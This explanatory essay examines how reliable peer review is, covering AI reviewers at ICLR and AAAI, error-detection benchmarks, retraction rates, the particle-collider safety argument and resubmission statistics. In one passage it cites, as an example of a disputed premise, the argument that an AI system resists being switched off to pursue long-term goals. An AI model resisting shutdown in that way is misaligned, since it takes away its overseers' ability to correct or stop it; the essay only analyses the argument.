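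The model found an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Most were minor, and longer papers would account for some of the increase. All of these papers had passed peer review, so acceptance does not mean a paper is free of checkable errors. But a count of mistakes doesn't distinguish a flaw that ruins a paper from a wrong sign in an equation that nothing else depends on, which gives a reader little reason to doubt the conclusion.

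Adding a search like this to the review of AI safety papers would take little work. For the monitoring tool with the 95% catch rate, a model could check whether the percentages match the tables and whether the formulas are right. But if the authors had run five tests and reported only one, that would be the kind of omission that every system in Litvak's benchmark failed to detect.

### AI reviewers at real conferences

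In 2025, ICLR used a tool built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to check more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague comments, apparent misunderstandings and rude language. When the tool found any, it sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. According to the NeurIPS slides, 27% of reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews, and they adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Human judges preferred the revised reviews, and reviewers participated more in the later discussion with authors.

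Acceptance rates did not change significantly. This doesn't mean the tool failed, since it was built to make reviews clearer, not to find errors in papers, but clearer reviews don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed some of the reviewers. These reviewers welcomed help with clarity but doubted that the feedback had much substance, and resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement of a paper.

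AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and gave each of 22,977 submissions one complete AI review, clearly labelled and without a score. The founders of the Alignment journal, a new journal for AI alignment research, summarise the results on their blog. Each review cost less than a dollar. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest leads in finding technical errors. But 49% of reviewers said the AI had missed things a human would catch, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. Its main weaknesses were that it judged novelty and significance poorly, overemphasised small points and wrote too much.

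Survey ratings may be too high for needlessly long reviews. In another of Shah's experiments, his team padded reviews with repetition that added no information. People rated the padded versions 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals, and also rated them higher for how well they supported their points. The AAAI ratings are therefore weaker evidence than a count of planted errors would be, although the specific advantage in technical errors fits the benchmark results.

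### Generous scores and empty agreement

Some models also give generous scores. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all gave rejected papers a median score of 4 out of 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them a median of 6, the same as the others gave accepted papers, and scored 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8.

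An editor who knows about this can correct for it, because Gemini's median score for accepted papers was also two points higher. The other models weren't lenient, and were harsher than humans on the papers that ICLR had chosen for talks. None of the three models could distinguish those papers from ones accepted as posters. This doesn't look like a serious weakness, given that the 2021 NeurIPS committees were barely better than chance at agreeing on their top papers. The human scores were also bound to match ICLR's decisions better, because they had been used to help decide which papers got talks.

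AI reviewers could be very consistent without being accurate, and the two are easy to confuse. A program that accepted every paper with an even number of pages, for example, would be perfectly consistent. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the NeurIPS two-committee design with AI reviewers and presents the results as evidence that its system is reliable, but agreement between committees doesn't show that their decisions are correct.

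Models can also agree with one another by giving everything nearly the same score. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, then had models rate them too. The models' scores bunched just above the middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

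Bao and colleagues improved a fairly small model's judgement by training it on the scientists' ratings. It then picked the hypothesis that a scientist preferred between 62% and 69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality being rated. Two human reviewers at the same conference agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. Poor judgement of this kind may therefore result partly from what developers train models to do, though a model trained on scientists' preferences would also learn their prejudices.

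Litvak's results suggest that a conference using AI reviewers should use several different models. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors, while adding different models raised the total from 71 to 91, and the commercial tools brought it to 93. A conference that replaced three human reviewers with three copies of one model would get much the same review three times, with the same errors missed. Lawrence's preference for inconsistent errors over consistent ones applies even more strongly here, because authors could run the same model before submitting and fix only the problems it flags.

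### When the error is a disputed premise

All these experiments need someone who knows where the errors are. An editor can plant some kinds of error in a conceptual argument but not others.

The first section gave the example of an AI system that resists being switched off because it could not otherwise reach its long-term goal. An editor could plant an error in this argument by changing its conclusion from "almost any long-term goal" to "any goal at all", which the premises don't support, and then check whether reviewers notice. The editor could also plant contradictions, shifts in the meaning of a word and misquoted sources. The results above probably apply to these errors, at least roughly, so human reviewers would probably miss many of them and a good AI model would probably be worth using as a second reader.

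An editor could also delete something, such as an assumption the argument depends on or the best-known objection to it. Reviewers seem less likely to notice a deletion. Omissions were the only errors that every system in Litvak's benchmark missed, and the BMJ's reviewers had particular trouble with errors of context. A missing objection seems closer to these errors than to a faulty calculation.

Experts disagree about whether future AI systems will have long-term goals. If an editor declared that premise a planted error, a reviewer who let it pass might simply disagree with the editor. The editor couldn't calculate a detection rate because there would be no correct answer to score reviewers against.

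A small study of medical reviews suggests that reviewers pay less attention to premises than to other problems. In *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur rated the reviews of 12 articles on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4.5 for dealing with errors in the study itself, but only 2 for questioning the beliefs behind it, such as whether the diagnostic categories made sense or how a treatment was supposed to work. These ratings depend on Arthur's view of which beliefs needed questioning, and a reviewer who thought the categories were fine had no reason to raise them. Missing a bad premise matters more in a conceptual argument, which has little left if its premises fail, than in a medical trial, which can produce useful data even if its categories are dubious.

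Greenhalgh complained that the BMJ treated review as spotting errors, when a reviewer's real work is interpretation and judgement. Researchers can test judgement without planting errors, by comparing a reviewer's choices with those of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

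With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The original 60% is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a score slightly below chance would not show that a model tends to prefer the worse proposal. But newer models did not do clearly better, even though they should have if judging proposals had improved along with finding errors.

The 77% for humans also limits what the test can measure. Experts disagree about many of these pairs, and their choice counts as correct only because no better standard is available. If most of them shared a mistaken assumption about which safety research is useful, a reviewer who recognized the mistake would score lower.

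## The particle-collider safety argument and what retraction rates show

Physicists once relied on a mistaken shared assumption when they argued that experiments in particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, could not destroy the Earth. Critics worried first about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and then about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

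*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three disasters that people feared particle collisions could cause. A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallows the planet. It might produce a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that converts the ordinary matter it meets into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and apparently leave nothing alive.

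### Why physicists thought the colliders were safe

Their main argument was that the same kinds of collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Moon and the Earth's atmosphere, many of them with far more energy than a collider can produce. The Moon still exists, so such collisions are presumably harmless.

This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon keeps moving so fast that it has little chance to react with other matter. Particles in a collider meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to be dangerous. In 1999 Dar, De Rújula and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any resulting strangelets until newly forming stars absorbed them, and dangerous strangelets would then make stars explode more often than astronomers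 observe. From this they estimated that the risk was less than two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

Other physicists reviewed this work quite thoroughly. *Physics Letters B* published the 1999 paper, and *Reviews of Modern Physics* published a version of Brookhaven's own safety review. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites two more safety reviews, from 2003 and 2008, by groups of physicists working for CERN. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the 2008 review.

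But in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Even if these disasters were common and most planets didn't last long, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival can't by itself show that disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument using a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from colliders was less than one in a trillion per year.

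The reviewers had missed a real flaw, but the conclusion still held. Ord and colleagues emphasise the missed flaw. If experts could overlook a gap in such an important argument, it is hard to be nearly certain that the next argument has none.

### A tiny risk is only as good as its argument

When physicists calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, they assume that their calculation is right. Ord and colleagues call the disaster X and use A for the statement that the argument is sound. The calculation gives P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, but the public wants to know P(X), the probability of disaster whether or not the argument is sound.

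To get from one to the other, split the possible disasters into those that happen although the argument is sound and those that happen when it is flawed. The probability of the first kind is the chance that the argument is sound multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. The second kind works in the same way, and adding the two gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the stated risk of disaster is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk.

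Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation until the stated risk was one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. To reduce the total, they would need to make a flaw less likely or show that a flaw would not matter much.

Peer review can make a flaw less likely, but not by enough to restore the original figure. The invented venue in the first section had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so acceptance there would cut the chance of a flaw from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,700, and the total risk to about one in 2.7 million. To reduce the second term to one in a billion, the venue would have to accept sound papers a thousand times as often as flawed ones. Reviewers miss most of the errors that editors deliberately plant, so they are far less selective than that.

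Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds, which differ in how easily a reviewer could find them:

- **Calculation.** The authors get the sums wrong. One check of papers in *Nature* and the BMJ found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.
- **Model.** The authors leave out something that matters. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman.
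- **Theory.** The background science is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactive decay heats it from inside.

An AI reviewer may now be good at catching the first kind. No reviewer in Kelvin's day could have caught his error, because nobody knew about radioactivity.

Long arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. The 1999 strangelet paper takes about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, three times the figure in the example.

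### Using retractions to estimate the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues also used retractions to gauge how often published arguments are flawed. A paper is retracted when the journal or conference that published it formally withdraws it. A 2007 analysis of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, found 0.63 retractions per 10,000 papers. It also estimated that the rate would be between 10 and 100 per 10,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The optimistic end of that range is one in a thousand, and Ord and colleagues treat even the adjusted rate as a minimum because serious flaws can go unnoticed.

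Journals now retract many more papers. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, counted more than 49,000 retracted articles among the nearly 42 million that journals in a large index published between 2000 and 2024:

| Field | Retracted articles per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Physics | 3.5 |
| All fields | 11.8 |
| Clinical and life sciences | 14.7 |
| Electrical engineering and computer science | 34.0 |
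| Human-computer interaction (part of the field above) | about 899 |

By one count, publishers issued a record of over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, then more than 10,000 in 2024 and 9,000 in 2025. Totals vary between databases. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, the annual summary of an open database of retracted work, gives only 6,844 notices for 2025, although it also shows a fall from the year before.

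The rate for clinical and life sciences is about 23 times the MEDLINE figure from 2007, though the two databases cover different papers. Zhou and colleagues link the surge mainly to organised fraud, including "paper mills", businesses that sell fabricated papers. Better software for detecting plagiarism and copied images has also helped journals find more cases. The increase is therefore unlikely to reflect a comparable decline in the quality of biomedical reasoning.

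### Most retractions are not about bad reasoning

Ord and colleagues explicitly set fraud aside, which made sense given the figures they had. In one study of retractions from 1982 to 2002, 62% were due to honest mistakes. The mix looks different today in RetractBASE, where the largest category is fake peer review (16.6% of records), followed by manipulated data and images (10.9%) and plagiarism (6.8%). Methodological flaws account for 1.9%.

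Other classifications give honest mistakes a larger share. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 12,651 retractions, each of which could list several reasons. Errors or unreliable results were listed for 27%, and paper mills or manipulated review for 22%. But "unreliable results" is ambiguous. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*, which used a much smaller sample, counts unreliable data as misconduct and attributes 63% of retractions to misconduct and 21.5% to honest error.

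Retraction notices often don't make clear what happened. *Retractions of publications in radiomics* found that 11 of 20 notices in that field, which extracts measurements from medical scans, used standard wording that left readers unable to tell fraud from an honest mistake.

The estimate depends heavily on these labels. Multiplying the overall rate of 11.8 retractions per 10,000 papers by RetractBASE's 1.9% gives one retraction for methodological flaws in every 45,000 papers. Using the 27% for errors or unreliable results instead gives about one in 3,100. Both figures are rough because they combine databases that cover different papers, but a reader estimating the chance that an honest argument is flawed could get answers that differ by more than a factor of ten.

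Retraction also doesn't always mean that a conclusion is wrong, since a plagiarised paper may accurately copy a sound one. The total retraction rate includes retractions for many problems that are unlikely to apply to an argument by known physicists who show no sign of cheating.

In a small example from AI, a Google engineer withdrew a preprint in April 2025 after being called out for using AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). The headline includes the phrase "squared blunder", which looks like a garbled version of the statistical term "squared error". Readers had good reason to distrust the text, but a complaint about how someone wrote a paper doesn't identify a false step in its argument.

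### Most flawed papers are never retracted

The retraction rate also understates the share of papers that are flawed, because somebody has to notice a flaw, report it and persuade the publisher to act. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi, an 80-fold difference. Hindawi retracted papers en masse in 2023 after detecting manipulation of its editorial process. Its high rate reflects both how much fraud it had published and its decision to look for it, so another publisher's low rate may just mean that it has looked less hard.

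The number of papers a publisher retracts depends heavily on its policy. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computer science papers, has retracted 354 papers, but 98.3% of them relate to one incident. That leaves about six others in a catalogue going back to 1997. None of the 354 was retracted for plagiarism. It is hard to believe that ACM's authors have never plagiarised, and a more likely explanation is ACM's threshold for retraction, which it describes as "extremely high".

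Much AI research appears at conferences that almost never retract papers. *Position* explains that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction to it. They leave the decision to the authors, who rarely withdraw an accepted paper even after admitting a mistake. The computer science rate of 34 retractions per 10,000 papers comes from journals, so it is not evidence for or against the reliability of papers at NeurIPS or ICLR.

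Retraction is also slow. It typically comes about 2.4 years after publication, according to the Chinese news report *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026). *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median of 18 months in that field, though 18% of retractions took more than five years. Retractions for data errors took a median of 13 months, and those for misconduct took 18. Retraction rates for recent years are therefore too low, because journals have not finished retracting the papers they published in those years.

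Researchers continue to cite many retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* randomly sampled 400 retracted papers and found that 53% had been cited by at least one later work a year or more after the retraction. The median number of such citations was one. Some of these citations may mention the retraction, but a reader can't assume that a cited paper hasn't been retracted.

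The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine want journals to act faster and to treat correction as a normal part of science. Their report *Corrections and Retractions* recommends separating decisions about a paper's reliability from investigations of misconduct, which should make it easier for honest authors to admit mistakes. The Academies delayed the report in November 2026 because some references gave the wrong first names for authors, though these errors did not affect the findings. The Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that staff had added references while revising the report in response to peer review, and nobody had checked them again.

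Conceptual arguments are the hardest case for this kind of estimate because philosophers and physicists who find a flaw in an argument normally publish a reply, without the original being retracted. Tegmark and Bostrom criticized the collider argument in a new paper in *Nature*, so Ord and colleagues' best example of a flawed safety argument would not count toward a retraction rate. Physics has the lowest rate in the table, perhaps partly because physicists settle disagreements through published replies. Baas (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, similarly warns that differences between fields may reflect scrutiny and ease of retraction as well as research practices.

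Retractions show that serious flaws in published work are far more common than one in a billion, which is enough to support Ord and colleagues' main point. They don't show whether a particular collider paper or AI risk argument has a 0.1%, 1% or 20% chance of being flawed.

### What is the risk if the argument fails?

P(X | not A) is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the LHC, so they work backwards from how much risk people would accept. The world population was then about 6.5 billion. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from running the LHC, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) must then be below 0.15%. They think it would be overly bold to assume a number that low without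 a further argument.

A physicist could reasonably reply that 0.15% is enormous. Most flawed arguments for a machine's safety are about safe machines. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, found a flaw but no danger. The verdict is also very sensitive to P(X | not A), which nobody can measure. The second term gives 650 expected deaths if that probability is 0.1%, which is within the limit, but 1,300 if it is 0.2%, which is over the limit.

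It helps to use the word "flawed" consistently, because combining the frequency of small mistakes with the danger from fatal ones would exaggerate the risk. If the word includes every rounding error, flawed arguments are common, but a flaw is almost no evidence of danger. Flaws are rarer and each one matters more when the word covers only mistakes that destroy the argument. Retraction rates avoid some of this problem, since journals don't normally retract papers over rounding errors, but the rates also count papers retracted for fraud.

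The formula is a basic rule of probability, so the disagreement is about what numbers to put in it. It shows that nobody should simply accept the figure of one in a billion, but not that one in a million is right. The LHC has since run for years without disaster, but this can't settle which figure is right, because a machine with a one in a million risk would almost certainly have done the same.

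### Does the method make everything look dangerous?

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a safety argument doesn't always count against an action. Nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. But physicists had described specific ways in which colliders might cause a disaster.

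This answer works for pencils, but it relies on judging which mechanisms are plausible, and people disagree about that too. Someone who thinks strangelets are barely more credible than killer pencils will give P(X | not A) a tiny value, so the formula will add very little to their estimate of the risk.

Whether the method is worth using also depends on the stakes. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire doesn't justify a second report, but the same chance of a billion deaths does. Some tiny probabilities are also well founded, such as the odds below one in a million that lottery operators easily calculate.

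A related worry is that no safety argument can ever be good enough, since any new argument might be flawed as well. But a second argument helps if it can hold when the first fails. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 paper on black holes at the LHC has three layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost immediately.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth is still here.
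3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each layer had a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The failures are probably not fully independent, because the same two physicists wrote all three layers and may have made the same kind of mistake twice. Mangano was also one of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend having other people repeat the calculations, one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous, and another team assess it neutrally.

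They also apply the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take a stated risk of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The total risk is then about one in 10 million, or 100 times the stated risk.

### Arguments for danger

In the formula, A can also be an argument that something is dangerous. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. They also suspect that wishful thinking affects both sides, since advocates of an experiment hope to find it safe and protesters hope to find it dangerous.

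Suppose an AI company argues that its new model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a critic argues that the chance is 95%. A reader considers each argument separately and would put the risk at 5% if that argument turned out to be flawed. All these numbers are invented:

| | Stated risk | Total if the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed | Total if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
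| Company's argument for safety | 0.01% | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Critic's argument for danger | 95% | 77% | 50% |

Doubt moves both estimates towards 5%. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the company's figure rises a hundredfold, although only by one percentage point, and the critic's figure falls by 18 points. A more moderate estimate would change much less, so if the critic had argued for 10%, the figure would fall only to 9%.

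A reader who finds a fatal flaw in the critic's argument should go back to an estimate of 5%, not to zero. Likewise, a flaw in the company's argument doesn't prove its model is dangerous, though it might justify an estimate above 5% if the company knows the model best and this was its best case.

Several arguments support a conclusion more strongly if they don't depend on the same premise, as with the three layers of the black-hole argument. Three arguments for danger that all assume future AI systems will have long-term goals will all fail if that assumption is wrong. The same is true of three arguments for safety that all rely on the same test of what a model can do, if that test is flawed.

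## Where rejected papers go

A rejection often doesn't keep a paper out of the literature, because the authors can send it to another venue, where new reviewers usually don't know about the first decision. Getting a paper accepted somewhere is therefore easier than getting it accepted at a particular venue, and is weaker evidence of its quality. Once a paper is published, journals rarely retract it.

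### The papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014

NeurIPS rejected 1,264 papers in 2014. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence searched for them seven years later on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. They counted a paper as a match if it had a similar title and listed the original submission's contact author as an author.

| Where they found the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
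| At another venue, or at a later NeurIPS | 427 |
| Only on arXiv | 177 |
| Online as a PDF with no venue | 76 |
| Nowhere | 584 |

At least a third of the rejected papers therefore appeared at a conference or in a journal. The real share may be much higher, because the search would miss a paper with a completely new title. If all 584 missing papers had come out somewhere, the share would be 80%.

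Nine outlets each published at least ten of the papers, 246 in total, and Cortes and Lawrence consider all nine top-tier. AAAI published 72, AISTATS (a conference on AI and statistics) 57, and ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, 33. Fifteen got into NeurIPS itself in a later year.

The next AAAI deadline came six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions. Authors had already seen their reviews, but six days is not long for new experiments. If they met that deadline, AAAI's reviewers probably read something close to the paper NeurIPS had just rejected.

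Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence found, the correlation between review scores and later citations was 0.22, so scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in citations. The correlation was lower among accepted papers, at 0.05, but part of the difference may be that rejected papers with higher scores went on to appear in better-known venues, where more people would read them. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the papers NeurIPS accepted, so the conference turned away some work that other researchers found very useful.

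### How manuscripts move between biology journals

The largest study of resubmission, *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns* (2012), comes from biology. The ecologist Vincent Calcagno and colleagues asked authors whether they had first sent their article to a different journal. According to McGill University's *Study of research-paper submissions sheds new light*, they emailed authors about more than 215,000 articles published between 2006 and 2008 and got histories for 37% of them. About 75% of those had gone first to the journal that published them.

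The 75% figure seems high, given how many papers journals reject. A reader comment on The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mapping the flow of rejected manuscripts* (2012) cites an average acceptance rate of 37.7% across more than 4,200 journals. If authors resubmitted every rejected paper until a journal accepted it, at that rate only about 38% of published papers would have been accepted on the first attempt. To reach 75%, authors would have to resubmit after only about 40% of rejections.

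Some authors give up, but the survey also had biases that would raise the figure. It covered only published articles in one index, so it missed papers that ended up outside it. Authors with an easy path to publication may also have been more willing to answer. And because Calcagno and colleagues asked only about the previous journal, they couldn't tell whether a paper had been rejected once or several times.

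They also found that resubmitted articles received more citations than articles published at the first attempt, though those that moved between different groups of journals received fewer. Calcagno's explanation is that review improves papers. The sociologist James Evans suggests that papers which challenge accepted ideas are more likely both to meet a hostile reviewer and to have an impact. A third possibility is that authors persist with their best papers and drop the rest.

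The data can't separate these explanations, and another commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen calls the difference in citations tiny. That difference is weak evidence that resubmission makes papers better, and even weaker evidence that it makes them more correct.

### Five tries at the same test

Suppose a paper has a chance p of acceptance each time its authors submit it, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance of rejection is 1 − p for one try and (1 − p)ⁿ for n tries in a row. The paper gets in unless every try fails, so:

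chance of acceptance within n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The invented venue in the first section accepted 40% of sound papers and 15% of flawed ones. If authors can try up to five such venues, 92% of sound papers get in somewhere, and so do 56% of flawed ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to about 1.7.

| Number of tries (n) | Sound papers accepted by then | Flawed papers accepted by then | Likelihood ratio for "accepted within n tries" | Likelihood ratio for "accepted on try n, after rejections" |
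|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 64% | 28% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 78% | 39% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 92% | 56% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.1 |

A reader who starts with 50% confidence in a paper should go up to 73% on learning that it was accepted on its first submission, but only to 62% on learning that it was accepted within five submissions. The last column is for a reader who knows the whole history. Four rejections followed by an acceptance give a ratio below 1, so this reader should trust the paper less than before learning anything about its reviews.

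Repeated rejection, however, is strong evidence that a paper is flawed. Only 8% of sound papers are rejected five times, compared with 44% of flawed ones, so a reader who was 50% confident that a paper was sound would drop to about 15% after learning of five rejections. But authors don't usually disclose that five venues have rejected their paper.

### When the tries aren't independent

In practice, decisions about the same paper are correlated. In the 2014 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 17.5% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 26% for all papers. If every venue made the same decision about a paper, resubmitting would never change the outcome and the ratio would stay at 2.7.

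Between the extremes, the effect depends on which papers reviewers agree about. Suppose half of the flawed papers have an obvious fault that every venue catches, and the other half have a 30% chance of acceptance on each try. The average chance is still 15%, but only 42% of flawed papers get in within five tries, and the ratio is 2.2 instead of 1.7. Shared prejudice against some sound papers lowers the ratio. If half of the sound papers are unfashionable and have a 10% chance on each try, while the rest have a 70% chance, only 70% of sound papers get in within five tries. With every flawed paper again at 15% per try, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

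Revision matters at least as much. Authors may respond to a rejection by improving the writing and leaving the flaw alone. If this raises a flawed paper's chances by five percentage points at each new try, 77% of flawed papers get in within five tries and the ratio drops to 1.2. (This assumes that sound papers gain nothing from better writing.)

But authors may also fix the flaw before resubmitting. If the pool starts with equal numbers of sound and flawed papers, and a fifth of the remaining flawed papers become sound after each rejection, then after five rounds about 75% of the published papers are sound, slightly more than the 73% among papers accepted at the first try. This is the best argument for resubmission. The first venue's reviewers have done useful work, even though its acceptance statistics don't reflect it. We don't know how often authors make such fixes, and we can't learn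 it from the citation data from biology.

When authors give up early, the ratio moves back towards its first-try value. If they resubmit after only 40% of rejections, as the biology figures would imply, the ratio is about 2.3, however long the most persistent keep resubmitting. It would be higher if authors gave up more often on flawed papers because they recognised the problem, and lower if they gave up more often on sound papers because they were discouraged.

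The formula also assumes that every venue has the same standards. In biology, authors mostly moved to journals with slightly lower impact factors, where articles receive fewer citations on average. If the last stop is a journal that accepts anything for a fee, every paper whose authors are willing to pay will eventually be published, and a reader who knows only that a paper was published somewhere learns nothing about its soundness.

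### Rejections that readers don't see

A paper with any of these histories can be described as "published in a peer-reviewed venue." "Accepted by this venue on the first try" is narrower and, with the invented numbers, better evidence, but readers can seldom verify it because published papers don't normally list the venues that rejected them. Cortes and Lawrence could trace the rejected papers because they had chaired the conference and had the list, while Calcagno and colleagues had to ask the authors.

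ICLR is a partial exception because it publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. If the paper on the monitoring tool with the 95% catch rate appears in a journal, a reader can search for an earlier ICLR submission and check whether the authors answered the reviewers' objections. But the search can miss an earlier rejection if the authors changed the title or submitted to a venue that keeps its rejections private.

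### More papers than reviewers

Resubmission also takes up reviewers' time. If a conference accepted a quarter of papers at random and authors resubmitted until they got in, each paper would need four submissions on average. With three reviews per submission, that would be 12 reviews per paper.

In September 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, announced a limit on how many papers it would review. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. From October, each submission must name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair. One person can cover at most two submissions, which may mean up to ten reviews. Authors can nominate someone who is not an author of the paper, but that person must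 vouch that it is ready for consideration at a top conference.

Papers without such a person enter a lottery for spare reviewing capacity, and those not selected are desk-rejected. Newcomers get no exemption for their first submission. Nobody may submit more than 20 papers per cycle, or more than five as first author.

A lottery reduces sound and flawed papers' chances of acceptance by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, but it does make rejection less informative. Requiring authors to review papers in return for submitting their own might also discourage them from resubmitting the same paper repeatedly, which would keep the ratio closer to its value for a first submission. The burden would fall mainly on outsiders, who have fewer colleagues to ask for help.

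Preprint servers have a similar problem even though they don't carry out peer review. Volunteer moderators at arXiv check whether each submission meets basic scholarly standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions that arXiv received in three Septembers:

| September | Submissions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

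The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools, which make some research tasks faster. The 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up far too much of the moderators' time. He said this could delay good papers by days or weeks.

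Since October 1, 2026, each person can submit at most two papers a month to arXiv and have at most three under consideration at once. Moderators previously set limits case by case. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. The cap applies to a paper's submitter, not its co-authors, so the academic blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

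Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, the first month of the cap, to 42,152. Part of the increase came from October being a day longer than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too little to show whether the cap works, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

### Review before the preprint

An earlier arXiv rule matters more for conceptual arguments about AI. On October 31, 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv's computer science section will consider them. According to 404 Media, arXiv's staff complained of receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". They presented the rule as stricter enforcement of existing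 practice.

Arguments without results had an uncertain place on arXiv even before moderators began to expect proof of review for position papers. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces and proposals for future research among the things arXiv typically does not accept. *Moderating principles* (2022), which covers the computer science section, excludes short papers that sketch an idea without substantive results, even if the idea is new and a workshop has published it. Before they expected proof of review, moderators made exceptions for position papers they thought worthwhile.

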